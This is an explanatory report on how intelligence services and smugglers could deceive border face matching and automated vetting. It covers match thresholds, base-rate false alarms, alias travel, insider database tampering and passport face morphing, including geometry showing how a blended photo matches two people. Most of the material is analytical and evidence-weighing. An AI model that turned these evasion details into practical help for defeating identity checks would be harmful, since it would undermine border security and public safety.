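# How foreign intelligence services could deceive AI screening: face matching, automated vetting and the problem of unexplained decisions

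## How do face matching and automated vetting reach a decision?

A screening system is software that helps officials decide whether to let through, stop, clear or further examine a person. States use these systems at borders, in visa offices and in the agencies that grant access to secrets. Most use either face matching or automated vetting. Face matching computes how similar two face images are, usually to check whether the person at the desk is the one pictured in the passport. Automated vetting scores or flags a person based on records such as travel history, finances, police databases, online activity or answers on a form. Officials act on the output of both, so a foreign intelligence service may try to influence it to get an officer across a border or a recruit into a ministry.

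The largest figures come from the United States. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) agency that staffs border crossings, announced on 5 October 2026 that it had verified more than one billion travellers by face. Infobae's *Más de 1.000 millones de viajeros ya fueron verificados con reconocimiento facial* (2026) reports that CBP said the system was more than 98% accurate and credited it with exposing more than 600,000 overstays and more than 2,300 attempts to impersonate someone else since 2018. Biometric Update's *CBP face biometrics reach 1B travelers checked in 25 years since 9/11* (2026) reports that CBP now matches faces on entry at every US airport with international arrivals, on exit at 66 airports, at 42 seaports and in all pedestrian lanes at the northern and southwestern land crossings. The gap in coverage is departure by land. A rule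 in force since 26 December 2025 lets CBP photograph non-citizens when they leave as well as when they enter, but CBP acknowledged that it still had no feasible way to do this broadly at land and sea ports, according to Biometric Update's *CBP tests walk-through facial recognition for long-elusive land-border biometric exit*.

The European Union's counterpart, the Entry/Exit System, began a phased rollout in October 2025. For non-EU nationals on short stays, it replaces passport stamps with a central record of each crossing, linked to a facial image and fingerprints.

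### One traveller's route through the checks

Suppose a woman applies for a visa to fly to the United States. Her vetting begins long before a camera photographs her face. The State Department sends her online application to the Automated Targeting System (ATS), a CBP tool that compares people and cargo with government databases, and CBP reports back whether DHS holds any derogatory information about her. When she books a flight, ATS also receives her reservation and passport details. According to DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment Update for the Automated Targeting System* (2017), ATS compares such data with the government's terrorist watchlist, outstanding warrants and patterns that CBP regards as suspicious. This happens before she arrives, and an officer reviews any match.

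HS Today's *CBP Completes Simplified Arrival Expansion at All U.S. Airports* describes how a traveler pauses for a photograph at the arrival desk. When the officer queries her travel document, the system retrieves the passport or visa photo that the government already holds and compares it with the new one. This is one-to-one matching, which compares a live face with one claimed identity. In other set-ups, the reference photo comes from the passport itself. Officers following CBP's quick reference card for one-to-one comparison scan the e-passport, whose chip stores the holder's photograph and a digital signature from the issuing state. The signature proves that nobody has altered the file since the passport office wrote it, but not that the photograph was an honest likeness in the first place.

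CBP also has a quicker method, the Traveler Verification Service, which is the central matching service behind its airport cameras. According to Biometric Update's *CBP seeks walk-through biometric facial comparison at 38 airport terminals*, the service compares a live photograph with a temporary gallery of the travellers CBP expects and returns a result within seconds. This is one-to-many matching, but the list is short and the traveller is expected to be on it. A watchlist search uses similar software, but almost nobody who walks past the camera is expected to be on the list.

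If something fails to match, or matches when it should not, an officer takes over. For a new walk-through lane for pre-approved travellers, CBP will accept a "no facial match" result for up to 5% of passengers, and each installation must handle up to 3,500 passengers a day. At those limits, an installation would fail to match 175 people daily, nearly all of whom would be who they claim to be. Diane Sabatino, a senior CBP official, says that frontline staff "are always the final decision-makers" (quoted in Oakland, *CBP's Digital Identity Plan Hones In on Advanced Biometrics Tech*). Officers can catch impostors. At the Pacific Highway crossing from Canada, an officer noticed a mismatch and found that an unvaccinated bus passenger was travelling on her sister's US passport, HS Today reports. But people tend to defer to automated outputs, and an officer who sees a match has little reason to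 look twice. Just Security points out this tendency in criticising DHS for treating human review as enough to make a system harmless.

CBP must discard photographs of US citizens within 12 hours, but DHS can keep those of non-citizens for up to 75 years, according to PhillyVoice's *Philly airport installs new biometric tech to speed up inspections* (2026). Each visit by a non-citizen therefore adds a photograph that the government can compare with those taken on later visits.

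### From a face to a score

A matcher starts by finding the face in the picture and rotating and scaling it to a standard position. A neural network then converts the picture into an embedding, a list of often several hundred numbers. Developers train the network on very large sets of labelled photographs, adjusting it until pictures of the same person produce embeddings close together and pictures of different people produce embeddings far apart. Only the distances between embeddings are meaningful, and no single number represents a feature such as the width of the nose or the colour of the eyes.

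A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings *a* and *b*:

*s* = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

The score *s* is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. The operator chooses a threshold *T*, and the system declares a match whenever *s* is at least *T*. With a threshold of 0.60, the system opens the gate at a score of 0.61 and calls an officer at 0.59. These figures are invented because operators do not publish the real ones.

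The threshold, *T*, sets two error rates. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts as the same person, and the false non-match rate is the share of comparisons of the same person that it wrongly rejects. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests commercial matchers, writes these as FMR(*T*) and FNMR(*T*) in its report on one-to-one matching (NIST, 2020). Scores for the same person and scores for different people overlap, because people age, turn their heads and stand in bad light, and because some people look alike. Raising *T* therefore lets fewer impostors through but rejects more honest travellers, and lowering it does the reverse. Only a better model or better photographs can reduce both errors.

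A claim such as "98% accurate" is therefore not very informative without the type of error counted and the threshold used. In a scorecard for a fingerprint matcher, NIST calls any single performance number inadequate for this reason.

The consequences of an error also depend on which check it occurs in. At the passport check, a false match admits an impostor and a false non-match delays an honest traveller. At the watchlist check, a false match stops an innocent person and a missed match lets a wanted person in. An intelligence officer using someone else's identity needs to match the passport photo without matching a watchlist entry.

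At a threshold that lets through one false match in a million comparisons, the best current matchers wrongly reject 0.14% of genuine travellers when comparing a visa photo with a picture taken at the border, according to Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 face verification results reveal wide accuracy gaps across applications*. The best rate is 0.28% when both pictures come from the border and 3.72% with pictures from self-service kiosks, where people look away from the camera and the light varies. In NIST's previous update, of 1 September 2026, one newcomer had a rate of 0.53% on the kiosk images and everyone else was between 3.7% and 4%, according to Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (2026). Leaving that outlier aside, going from a good photograph to a poor one raises the error rate far more than going from the best vendor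 to the tenth best.

The "one in a million" false match rate is an average, and errors are more common in some groups than in others. In the September results, the disparity was greatest for West Africans among regional groups in 97.3% of the algorithms, for women between the sexes in 98.8%, and for people aged 65 to 99 among age groups in 98.2%. A single threshold can therefore be strict for one population and lax for another. The rate also covers only accidental matches between different people, so it does not show how often a system would accept someone who deliberately finds a lookalike or borrows a sister's passport.

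### Searching a list, and why most alarms are false

An error rate of one in a million sounds negligible, and for one comparison it is. A watchlist search makes one comparison for every name on the list. If the false match rate per comparison is *f* and the list has *N* entries, and if we treat the comparisons as independent, the chance that an innocent traveller matches at least one entry is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

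which is close to *N* × *f* as long as that product is small. With *f* at one in a million and a watchlist of 10,000 people, the result is about 1%. Out of a million innocent travellers, roughly 10,000 raise an alarm.

The number of innocent travellers, per million, who would raise an alarm varies steeply with both quantities:

| People on the list | False match rate of 1 in a million | False match rate of 1 in 100 million |
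|---|---|---|
| 300 | 300 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 9,950 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 632,000 | 9,950 |

If ten of the million travellers are on the list of 10,000 and the system finds all ten, officers face about 9,960 alarms, of which only about one in a thousand is genuine. This is the base-rate problem. When the people being sought are rare enough, even a very low rate of false alarms produces alarms that are nearly all false. The problem does not come from bad engineering, and it also affects tests for rare diseases.

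No sensible operator would accept a false match rate of one in a million against a long list. At one in 100 million, the same search yields about 100 false alarms alongside the ten true matches, which is manageable. But the lower rate requires a higher match threshold, which misses more of the people on the list, especially if the camera caught them at a bad angle. The system might find only nine of the ten, or seven, and the staff reviewing the matches would not know it had missed anyone.

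For this kind of search, NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) uses separate measures that take the size of the list into account. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people not on the list that still return someone. The false negative identification rate is the share of searches for people on the list that fail to find them. Biometric Update's *Idemia PS face biometrics score high accuracy at scale* reports that, with false positives held at 0.3%, the newest matcher from the French company Idemia missed 0.13% of people when comparing visa photos with border photos, down from 0.22% for the version NIST evaluated last year. It missed 4.74% with kiosk photos.

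NIST's galleries hold about 640,000 to 12 million identities, so by the simple formula above, a false positive rate of 0.3% means at most about five false matches per billion comparisons. The same rate also means 3,000 false alarms for every million innocent people searched.

CBP's totals show the same imbalance at the passport check. CBP caught some 2,300 impostors among a billion travellers, or a little over two per million. Its arrival system has a technical match rate of over 99% at the land ports, according to Biometric Update's *Land crossings remain the missing link in US biometric border system*. If 1% of a billion honest travellers had failed to match, there would have been ten million failures, more than 4,000 for each impostor caught. The true ratio could be much lower or higher, but the overwhelming majority of failed matches an officer sees will have ordinary causes, such as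 bad lighting or a new beard. No comparable count exists of the impostors who matched.

### Vetting a record

Face matching is easier to test than automated vetting because two photographs either show the same person or do not. NIST can assemble pairs whose answer it knows and count the mistakes. Whether an applicant "poses a risk" is partly a prediction and partly a judgement, and the evidence that would settle it usually never arrives. A refused applicant has no chance to prove harmless, and a cleared employee who spies but is never caught goes into the records as a success. Vetting therefore has no equivalent of a false match rate, and any error rate that an agency computes from its own past decisions will reflect any mistakes in those decisions.

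Vetting software uses written rules, learned scores or both. In a rule-based system, people write the conditions for flagging an applicant, such as having visited a certain region and left a certain question blank. For learned scores, developers train a model on many past cases and their outcomes, and this training determines how much weight each item in a record carries. Officials can read a rule, even a foolish one. A learned score may depend on patterns that no official would have thought of or would defend.

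According to DHS, ATS screens travellers using rules, with patterns drawn from CBP officers' experience, analysis of trends in suspicious activity, law enforcement cases and raw intelligence. DHS says explicitly that ATS gives scores to cargo and vehicles but not to travellers. Two other descriptions appear to contradict this. In 2006 DHS described ATS as linking information to a level of risk "posed by each item and person". *Automated Targeting System*, by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group that has sued CBP for records, summarises a later DHS report as showing that the Transportation Security Administration scores air passengers. The accounts can be reconciled, because a level of risk need not be a numerical score and the Transportation Security Administration is a different agency from CBP.

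ATS is used to vet more than tourists. It takes in data from the electronic questionnaires the US government uses for background investigations, and DHS lists CBP's own employees and job applicants among the people the system vets.

Continuous vetting, run by the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, is the main American system for screening people who already hold a security clearance. Investigators used to re-examine clearance holders every five or ten years. Now automated checks of criminal, terrorism, financial and public records run for as long as a person has access, and staff decide whether each alert is valid and deserves an investigation. This describes record-matching followed by human review, and does not establish that a score from a machine-learning model decides anything.

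The EU is building a third kind of system for visitors who need no visa. The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS), created by a 2018 regulation, will check each application against databases and run it through "screening rules", which the regulation defines as an algorithm that enables profiling. The rules compare details such as the applicant's age range, sex, nationality, place of residence, education and occupation with combinations that officials have set as indicators of security, irregular migration or epidemic risks. After a hit, a person at a national office assesses the application, and the regulation forbids the office to refuse it automatically because of the hit. In a 2022 judgment on a related system, which screens air passenger records, the EU's Court of Justice ruled out self-learning software that changes the assessment criteria without human review.

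All the leading face-matching products use machine learning, but its role in vetting is less clear. DHS's public AI inventory includes CBP's use of AI to guide risk assessment at ports of entry, according to Potomac Officers Club's *New Artificial Intelligence Technologies Join DHS Use Case Inventory*, so learned models probably help decide who gets a closer look. It is unclear how large a part they play and whether they are part of ATS or separate from it. The evidence doesn't justify assuming that all of these systems are neural networks that judge travellers, or that none are.

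### Three reasons why nobody can see the reasons

People often call such systems "black boxes". The phrase runs together three different obstacles, and each of them blinds different people.

The most familiar reason for unexplained decisions at a border is government secrecy. The public version of the officers' card for one-to-one comparison has its first step, how to sign in, blacked out. DHS's AI inventory covers only unclassified and non-sensitive uses, according to GovWin's *DHS Artificial Intelligence Efforts Sustain Momentum and Funding*. Even that limited record is unstable. Press counts of the 2025 inventory range from 209 uses (MeriTalk) to 238 (Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026)), though both put 86 of them in law enforcement. FedScoop reported that CBP later withdrew the "high-impact" label from a tool for establishing travellers' identity by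 mobile device, gave no justification and erased the risk sections it had already filled in. This kind of secrecy prevents the public, the courts and, ideally, foreign intelligence services from examining the systems, but the agency itself still can.

A vendor's trade secrets can also prevent the agency using its system from learning how it works. DHS developed only 5% of the AI uses in its inventory entirely in-house, and only 16% of those it contracted out came with any information about the model's performance, according to New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory*. DHS may be able to ask contractors for more information case by case, but if it has to ask, the supplier knows more about the checkpoint than DHS does. Outsiders can find it hard to learn even the supplier's name. DHS first officially confirmed that the Japanese company NEC supplies the matching technology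 in a US immigration enforcement app in its January 2026 inventory, according to Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC*.

The last obstacle is complexity, which no clearance or contract removes. Even an engineer at the vendor who can see every number in the network cannot tell from them why two photographs scored 0.61. Some methods produce partial explanations, but they have limits of their own. Written rules are easier to trace. For cargo, ATS stores the result of an assessment with a record of which rules produced it, so an analyst can look up why a container stood out. An officer reviewing a face match has no such record, only the score and the two photographs.

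## Why would an intelligence service attack a screening system?

An intelligence service may want a screening system to make a mistake, or only to learn what information the system holds. Its aim determines which part of the system is worth attacking.

The most familiar aim is to move an officer across a border under a false name. Officers do this mainly to meet sources, many of whom cannot travel to meet them. According to *Hard target espionage in the information era* (Cunliffe, 2021), Russia restricts foreign travel for more than four million people in its government, military and security services, and members of China's Politburo need permission to go abroad even after they retire. To get in, the officer must pass the passport check, and every other search must miss any earlier record of the officer under a different name.

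An intelligence officer whom the other side already knows needs his entry on its alert lists to disappear, or the search to miss it. This used to be easy in the Schengen area, the group of European countries that have abolished checks at their shared borders. According to a secret CIA review, published by WikiLeaks as *CIA Advice for US Government Operatives Infiltrating Schengen* (2014), the area's common watchlist held no biometric data in January 2012, so a passport in another name would usually have been enough to avoid a match. Each country could change only its own entries, and an entry lapsed after five years unless that country renewed it. One insider in the right ministry could have removed an officer from a list the whole region relied on.

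To place an agent in a sensitive job, an intelligence service has to get them past automated vetting. This offers the most lasting reward, because a cleared employee can pass on secrets for years. The service either makes the agent's record look unremarkable or picks someone whose record already is. North Korea has done something similar, using false identities to get its remote workers hired by foreign companies.

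An intelligence service could learn whom the other side watches by copying its watchlist, without making the screening system err. It would then know which officers to stop sending and which of its sources are under suspicion. Former US officials, speaking anonymously, have claimed that American services stole biometric data from the Dubai and Abu Dhabi airports and that Chinese intelligence did the same at Bangkok's.

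A service might also try to get loyal people wrongly flagged. A false alarm could stall an able official's career or draw investigators away from a real agent. A deliberate one would be hard to notice, since nearly all alarms from a watchlist search are false. There appears to be no public case of a state doing this to a screening system, so for now it is only an inference from how the systems work.

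### How stored biometrics damaged cover travel

Most public evidence on cover travel concerns the CIA and Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, because their retired officers talk to journalists and some CIA documents have leaked. Russian and Chinese services presumably face the same difficulties, but much less is public about how they cope.

Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, a border officer who doubted a passport could examine little more than the paper, the stamps and the photograph. In a 2012 article that Gizmodo republished from Wired, former CIA officers say an operative could land in Dubai under one name, collect a second passport from the local CIA station to use at the hotel, and return later under a third. Mossad checked from time to time whether the method still worked. Michael Ross, who left Mossad in 2001, says its operatives would enter France on a document,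 change their appearance, and then enter Germany to see whether the two countries shared information.

Once a country keeps travellers' biometrics, an intelligence officer can no longer enter it under different names. A CIA veteran summed up the new rule as "one and done". The first visit ties the officer's face, fingerprints or iris to the name he used, so he can return only under that name. Schneier (2012) drew attention to the remark in *Biometric Passports Make it Harder for Undercover CIA Officers*. One of his readers pointed out that the problem for the officer is countries recording biometrics on arrival and searching them again later, rather than the passport chip.

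The best-known failure of cover in this period followed the killing of Mahmoud al-Mabhouh, a Hamas official, in a Dubai hotel on 19 January 2010. The killers entered on forged European passports. The National's *Britain expels Mossad agent* reports that twelve were British, copied from the passports of Britons living in Israel, with new pictures and signatures. Investigators compared the passport photographs with immigration records, credit card receipts and camera footage from the airport and several hotels, and picked out more than two dozen suspects. Interpol circulated the suspects' photographs and aliases, but investigators did not have their true names. Britain's foreign secretary, David Miliband, told Parliament that a state intelligence service had very probably made the forgeries and that British investigators had found a link to Israel, according to UK Parliament's *Statement* (2010).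 DW's *Diplomat expelled* (2010) reports that Britain expelled an Israeli diplomat.

Dubai was only partly the victory for biometrics that writers on espionage often describe. The team got in, did what it came to do and was exposed afterwards by people working through stored records. Public accounts do not credit any automatic face search. Dubai already had iris scanners, which officials said had caught 1,088 forged passports in a single year, but a scanner can only recognise an eye that is already on file. The lasting damage to the team came from the published photographs, which any country can now search against.

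The evidence from Europe is contradictory. One former official recalled that by 2012 the CIA had temporarily forbidden some officers to travel on missions in the EU, because member states were sharing airport biometric data so widely. But in January of that year the agency's analysts wrote that Schengen's biometric systems posed a "minimal identity threat" to officers travelling on US documents. The systems were designed to catch illegal immigrants and criminals, and Americans did not have to give fingerprints at the border. The analysts thought a careful officer's alias would survive a more thorough second inspection unless something else aroused suspicion. Both accounts could be true if the ban applied to officers using other countries' passports. The analysts expected the risk to those officers to grow as Europe began fingerprinting visa applicants. On the general level of risk, a written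 assessment from the time is better evidence than a memory recounted years later.

The analysts also said the threat would rise for all American travellers if Europe began taking biometrics from visitors who need no visa. The Entry/Exit System now does this, though it began ten years later than the 2015 date they expected. *The CIA Has a Problem With Biometric Surveillance* (Sternstein, 2014) quotes Janice Kephart, a former border counsel to the 9/11 Commission, who played down such worries. She said operatives had already found ways around biometric checks elsewhere and "can basically just adjust". She gave no examples, and by then she was running a trade association for the biometrics industry.

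In China, foreign intelligence officers risk being identified on the street as well as at the airport. The country began fingerprinting foreign travellers on entry in 2017, and the city of Guiyang tried out cameras that, according to their designers, could match any face to an identity card and trace the person's movements over the previous week. For a foreign officer, being followed is often worse than being refused entry, because he may lead his pursuers to a source. An American official told reporters that Chinese surveillance teams "always knew what we were doing and where we were". Cunliffe cites both the cameras and the complaint, but no case in which investigators have shown that face recognition was used to follow a particular officer. The CIA's deputy director for science and technology said in 2018 that in about 30 countries local services no longer followed its officers to meetings,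 because surveillance there was already so pervasive. She was describing surveillance in general, not just face recognition.

The CIA responded by cutting back on aliases. Former officials describe a "one country, one alias" rule, and one of them says fewer than 10% of people in the agency's operations branch regularly use alias passports or credit cards.

### A genuine passport in a false name

People smugglers cannot forge the digital signature on a passport chip, so they have to find a stolen passport whose owner resembles their client, or get a passport office to accept a morph, which is a photograph blended from two faces. In both cases the client's face does not exactly match the passport photograph, and the face-matching system may detect the difference.

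A state can get an officer past face matching under a false name without fooling the software. Suppose an officer visited a country in 2019 as Martin Vogel and returns in 2026 as Erik Lund. His government has issued him a new passport in Lund's name, with a recent, unaltered photograph. The chip's signature is valid because the proper authority signed it. The face-matching system compares his face with the photograph and returns a high score, since both show the same man. The system's false match rate is irrelevant because the match is correct. Only the name is false, and the system can't detect that by comparing his face with the passport photograph.

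A former senior official called the CIA's alias documents the best in the world because they are real. Staff collect their driving licences from a licensing office like anyone else. *Inside the Pentagon's Secret Undercover Army* (Arkin, 2021), a Newsweek investigation, describes a military unit that works with the State Department, Homeland Security and almost every US state to obtain authentic documents in false names. It cites an earlier report by a public broadcaster that Washington State alone had issued hundreds of valid licences to people who did not exist, without the governor's knowledge.

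A link to "Vogel" can expose "Lund". The CIA's review of Schengen describes two checks on the fingerprints that Europe takes from visa applicants. When someone applies, a one-to-many search looks for his fingerprints anywhere in the database, "possibly under another identity". At the border, a one-to-one comparison confirms that the traveller is the person who received the visa. Lund passes the border check every time, but the one-to-many search is likely to catch him if he also applied for a visa as Vogel.

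Face matching can do the same job if somebody runs the search. At the miss rates given earlier for Idemia's newest matcher, a returning officer would have about one chance in 770 of being missed when the search compares a visa photograph with a border photograph, and about one in 21 when it uses a picture from a self-service kiosk. Even the kiosk odds would deter most officers, and both figures are for people who were not trying to avoid recognition.

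But not every check includes such a search. If CBP builds its airport gallery of expected travellers from the passenger list, the gallery will hold Lund's photograph under Lund's name, and the face match will confirm that he is Lund. To find Vogel, the government has to search its older records, either when Lund applies for a visa or later. False matches are also harder to rule out when the search uses faces, because two people wrongly linked by a face search probably look alike. An official can usually see from photographs that a fingerprint search has linked two different people, but will have a harder time telling a spy from a stranger who resembles him.

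The natural targets for a state are therefore the stored collection and the one-to-many search. An officer is safe if the old record is gone, the old photograph is too poor to match, the search misses it, or the reviewer dismisses the alarm. Statewatch describes a planned European Common Identity Repository that is to bring together names, photographs and fingerprints from visa files, travel authorisations, asylum records and the Entry/Exit System. Officials will find it easier to connect Vogel with Lund, but an intruder will also have fewer places to look for the record he wants to change.

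### Bribery, recruitment and clean officers

Sceptics argue that a service with money and patience does not need to deceive a neural network, and plenty of historical evidence supports them. A corrupt official can let a traveller through. A recruit inside an immigration ministry can add, change or delete records, and a retired CIA operative told Wired that, shortly before he left, managers were preparing to ask officers to find such people. The service can send an officer who has never visited the country and so has no earlier record to match. It can also divide the work among several officers, each of whom always uses the same alias in that country, or hold the meeting somewhere else. CIA veterans suggested Cyprus, and former US officials say that Russian officers came to favour parts of Central and South America, including Peru, where biometric systems were less advanced.

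Arkin's account supports the same conclusion, although it is about undercover work. He writes that in 99 cases out of 100, people working undercover have no need to get past fingerprint readers. Most travel under their real names and change identity only after they arrive, while others slip across borders in places such as Pakistan and Yemen.

The older methods are also easier to test. A service can ask a recruited clerk for a small favour before it relies on him in an operation that could get an officer arrested. Someone who hopes to fool a face matcher usually doesn't know the threshold and may never have seen the model, so he finds out whether his method works when he is standing at the desk. Even if he is let in, he can't be sure the deception worked. Cunliffe thinks a suspicious counterintelligence service will most likely admit the traveller, mark him as a person of interest and follow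 him to see whom he meets.

Still, biometric records have closed some of these routes and narrowed others. An officer with no record gains one the first time he crosses a border that keeps his photograph. Dividing the work among officers with one alias each becomes harder as countries share data, because each officer then needs a single identity for a whole group of countries, such as the Schengen area under the Entry/Exit System. An officer's face or fingerprints may even be on file before his first trip, from a graduation picture on a classmate's blog or from stolen US personnel files. A bribed official can influence the checks at his own desk, but not a search that runs in a central database or that somebody repeats a year later.

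None of this stops a recruit who can edit the central database, so such people have probably become more valuable. A service therefore needs an AI attack only when an officer already on file under another name must return in person to a country where the service has no suitable insider. But a dependable weakness in a widely sold face-matching product might work for many officers and in every country that bought it, whereas a bribe buys one official. A service would have reason to invest in such a weakness even if it seldom needed it for any single trip.

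### What states are known to have done

The Dubai passports are the best-supported case of state deception at a border, because a government investigated them and publicly implicated another state. The passports were forged, and public accounts describe no attack on software.

SecurityWeek describes leaked CIA papers from 2009 about ExpressLane, a tool that copied data from partner services' biometric systems and could make the software expire if a partner withdrew the agency's access. The papers are good evidence that the CIA had a way to learn whom its partners had enrolled, but they don't show how often anyone used it. Arkin quotes a technician working for WikiLeaks who imagines American spies altering a record on the day an agent passes through and then changing it back. The technician says only that this is "not impossible", and the leaked tool is evidence only of copying records.

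Several other claims are credible but unconfirmed. Two former CIA officials said that in the mid-2000s the agency trained allied countries to use software that detects false passports. During that work, they said, officials discussed building in a secret way to monitor those countries' passport controls and let CIA operatives through unnoticed. One of them said something like this did happen, and that operatives moved through the Middle East more freely than they should have been able to. If he is right, a state has already tampered with a screening system through its supplier. However, the officials described ordinary document-checking software and did not mention machine learning.

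Russia faces a similar allegation. Cunliffe relays a report by Bellingcat, which investigates using open sources, about a man it calls Vadim, who worked for a company that provided IT services to the British consulate. Vadim says that in 2015 the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, forced him to create a hidden way into the UK visa network. The British Foreign Office denies that the Russian officers who poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal in 2018 obtained their visas this way. The allegation rests largely on Vadim's word, but the sceptics would expect an intelligence service to do what he describes and coerce an insider at a contractor.

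Arkin also makes the broadest claim about defeating border biometrics. He writes that about 60,000 people belong to a Pentagon effort called "signature reduction", which hides the identities of soldiers, civilians and contractors, and that part of this work is finding ways to defeat fingerprint and face checks at foreign borders. He mentions silicone sleeves that change a hand's fingerprints and masks that age a face. He spent two years on the story and examined more than 600 résumés and 1,000 job postings, but this is one journalist's account and most of his important sources are anonymous. The Defense Intelligence Agency would say only that signature reduction is a "term of art" for security measures. When Arkin asked a source who had trained with the sleeve whether it works, the source answered with a joke. Arkin names no border where the methods succeeded and gives no success rate.

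Laboratory work is a separate category, because researchers choose their conditions and risk nothing if they fail. Biometric Update's *McAfee points to a potentially scary problem with facial biometrics* describes an exercise in which the security company McAfee tried to get a hypothetical passenger who was on a no-fly list onto an airliner. The exercise shows that a face matcher can be a weak point, but the plan depended on human corruption as well as face recognition software and, in the outlet's judgement, on a great many lucky assumptions.

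There appears to be no confirmed public case of a state using an adversarial machine-learning attack on a working border or vetting system, either by altering an image so that the model misclassifies it or by corrupting the data it learns from. An attack could still have happened without becoming public. The ExpressLane papers took about eight years to become public, and only through a leak, and a successful attack on a matcher would leave a record that looks like any other traveller's. But the lack of confirmed cases is just as consistent with services having found, as Arkin's sources did in 99 cases out of 100, that they had no need to try.

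## Can two people use one passport photograph?

Two people can use one passport photograph where the passport office accepts a photograph supplied by the applicant. They do this with a morph, a picture blended from two or more faces so that it resembles each person. "The Magic Passport", a 2014 conference paper by Matteo Ferrara, Annalisa Franco and Davide Maltoni, gave the first academic description of the method, according to *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, NIST's guide for agencies on detecting morphs (Ngan and Grother, 2025).

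The attack takes an accomplice, who is a citizen with a clean record, and a traveller who could not get in under his own name. The accomplice applies for a passport in his own name, with his own papers, but hands in a morph, a picture that blends both men's faces. The clerk compares the picture with the man at the counter, sees a reasonable likeness and approves the application. The passport office prints the picture, stores it on the chip and signs the file. Later the traveller puts the passport on the reader at an airport gate, the software compares his face with the picture on the chip, and the gate opens.

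Everything about this passport is genuine except the photograph, which blends two people's faces. If a border officer asks the issuing country, it will confirm the name and number. The signature on the chip is also valid, because the passport office itself signed the morphed photograph. Ngan and Grother call this a "fraudulently obtained genuine" document, and an officer who inspects the paper, ink or electronics will find nothing wrong.

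An intelligence service can already get genuine passports in false names from its own government. A morph could get its officer a passport from a third country, perhaps one whose citizens need no visa, along with the life history of a real person. But the accomplice could reveal the arrangement. And if the officer crosses a border that stores his photograph and fingerprints under the accomplice's name, the accomplice can't safely cross it afterwards, because officials could compare his face with the officer's stored photograph instead of the morph in the passport. These points are inferred from how the attack works, as there appears to be no public case of a state using a morph. The documented users are activists and people smugglers.

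### Why one picture matches two faces

In *Face Re-morphing*, Jin, Nishigaki and Ohki (2026) write that a morph's embedding lies roughly between those of the two people whose faces it combines. They infer this from earlier experiments in which morphs scored highly against both people.

Some simple geometry shows why "between" can be close enough. Let *s* be the similarity between the two people's own embeddings. If the morph's embedding points exactly halfway between them, its similarity to each is

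√((1 + *s*) / 2)

For two strangers, *s* is near 0, so each scores about 0.71 against the morph. Both pass at the invented threshold of 0.60 from the earlier example.

But a live face never matches a photograph perfectly. Suppose the traveller would score 0.80 against an honest passport photograph of himself, because he has aged and the light is bad. If those changes make him look neither more nor less like the accomplice, his score against the morph is about 0.80 × 0.71, or 0.57, and the gate stays shut. With an accomplice who looks somewhat like him, at *s* = 0.3, his score is about 0.80 × 0.81, or 0.65, and the gate opens. The morph's embedding may not fall exactly halfway between those of the two faces, since the software blends pictures and not embeddings, but the example shows why resemblance matters. Ngan and Grother note that an alert official would usually notice a blend of a man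 and a woman, but that a blend of two people of the same sex and similar age and race is much harder to spot.

A threshold of 0.70 would stop both travellers, but it would also stop any honest traveller whose nine-year-old photograph scores 0.68. A morph can produce a middling score, but so can ageing, an injury, plastic surgery or a poor picture. Long-lived passports make this worse, and many countries still issue passports valid for ten years, according to Biometric Update's *iMARS workshop reveals progress and incident growth in face image morphing*.

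### Activists, smugglers and an unknown total

In September 2018 German activists blended the face of one of their members with that of Federica Mogherini, then the EU's foreign policy chief, and used the image to obtain an authentic German passport. *Face Image Morphing*, a conference talk by the biometrics researcher Christoph Busch (2022), uses the case to show that the threat is real. The case proves that a passport office would issue a passport with a blended photograph, but not that both people could have crossed a border with it.

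Busch cites a Slovenian police report of September 2021 that officers at Ljubljana airport had detected more than 40 morphing cases in the previous twelve months. Smugglers were selling Albanian citizens a package of a Slovenian passport and a route to Canada through Vienna and Warsaw. Biometric Update's *Bias and morphing remain challenges in face biometrics, but measures are improving* (2022) gives a Slovenian official's account of the 2020 cases, in which travellers paid €15,000 to €30,000 and passed through electronic gates, and a Polish border guard caught one of them. This is the best field evidence that working face matchers accept morphs, though it does not include which matchers the gates used or how strictly the operators had set them.

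The Slovenian count is uncertain. NIST slides give the total as over 40 "since 2020", citing a November 2022 talk by the deputy commander of the same airport police station. Either the police found very few new cases in the second year or somebody reused an old number.

Science Norway's *Manipulated photos enable two people to use the same passport* reports that border inspectors around Europe have found over 1,000 morphed passports, a later and much larger figure, but gives no source for the count. It also quotes Busch on people in Mali who buy a passport with a photograph that blends their own face with that of a European citizen of similar age and skin colour. Biometric Update's *Fraunhofer develops a system to address face morphing attacks in border control*, from September 2024, describes known instances as apparently limited. The two accounts are compatible, because a thousand cases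 is very few compared with the number of passports in use in Europe.

Specialists disagree widely on the scale of face morphing. Biometric Update's *Face morphing threat to biometric identity credentials' trustworthiness a growing problem* reports an informal poll at a 2020 conference in which 61% of respondents put the number of morphs detected over five years at 1 to 10, and 15% put it above 500.

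Ngan and Grother write that the true prevalence of morphing is unknown and hard to measure without detection software, and that traditional border and immigration work, not software, uncovered the known cases. Those cases are therefore a skewed sample. Border officers are more likely to notice a smuggling ring that sends dozens of clients along the same route with the same kind of passport than a state that makes one careful morph for one intelligence officer.

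### Why more accurate matchers have not solved the problem

Over seven years, matchers from five leading developers (Cognitec, Idemia, Innovatrics, Neurotechnology and ROC) became far better at recognising people in ordinary photographs, but their resistance to morphs improved little if at all. Mei Ngan of NIST presented these findings at a workshop in May 2026, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*.

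Such comparisons use the "mated morph presentation match rate", the share of morphs that match both contributors. A morph that matches only one of them counts as a failure because it is useless to the pair. *FATE MORPH*, NIST's continuing evaluation of morph detection, calculates the rate at a threshold that allows one false match in 10,000 and plots it against each matcher's miss rate on ordinary photographs.

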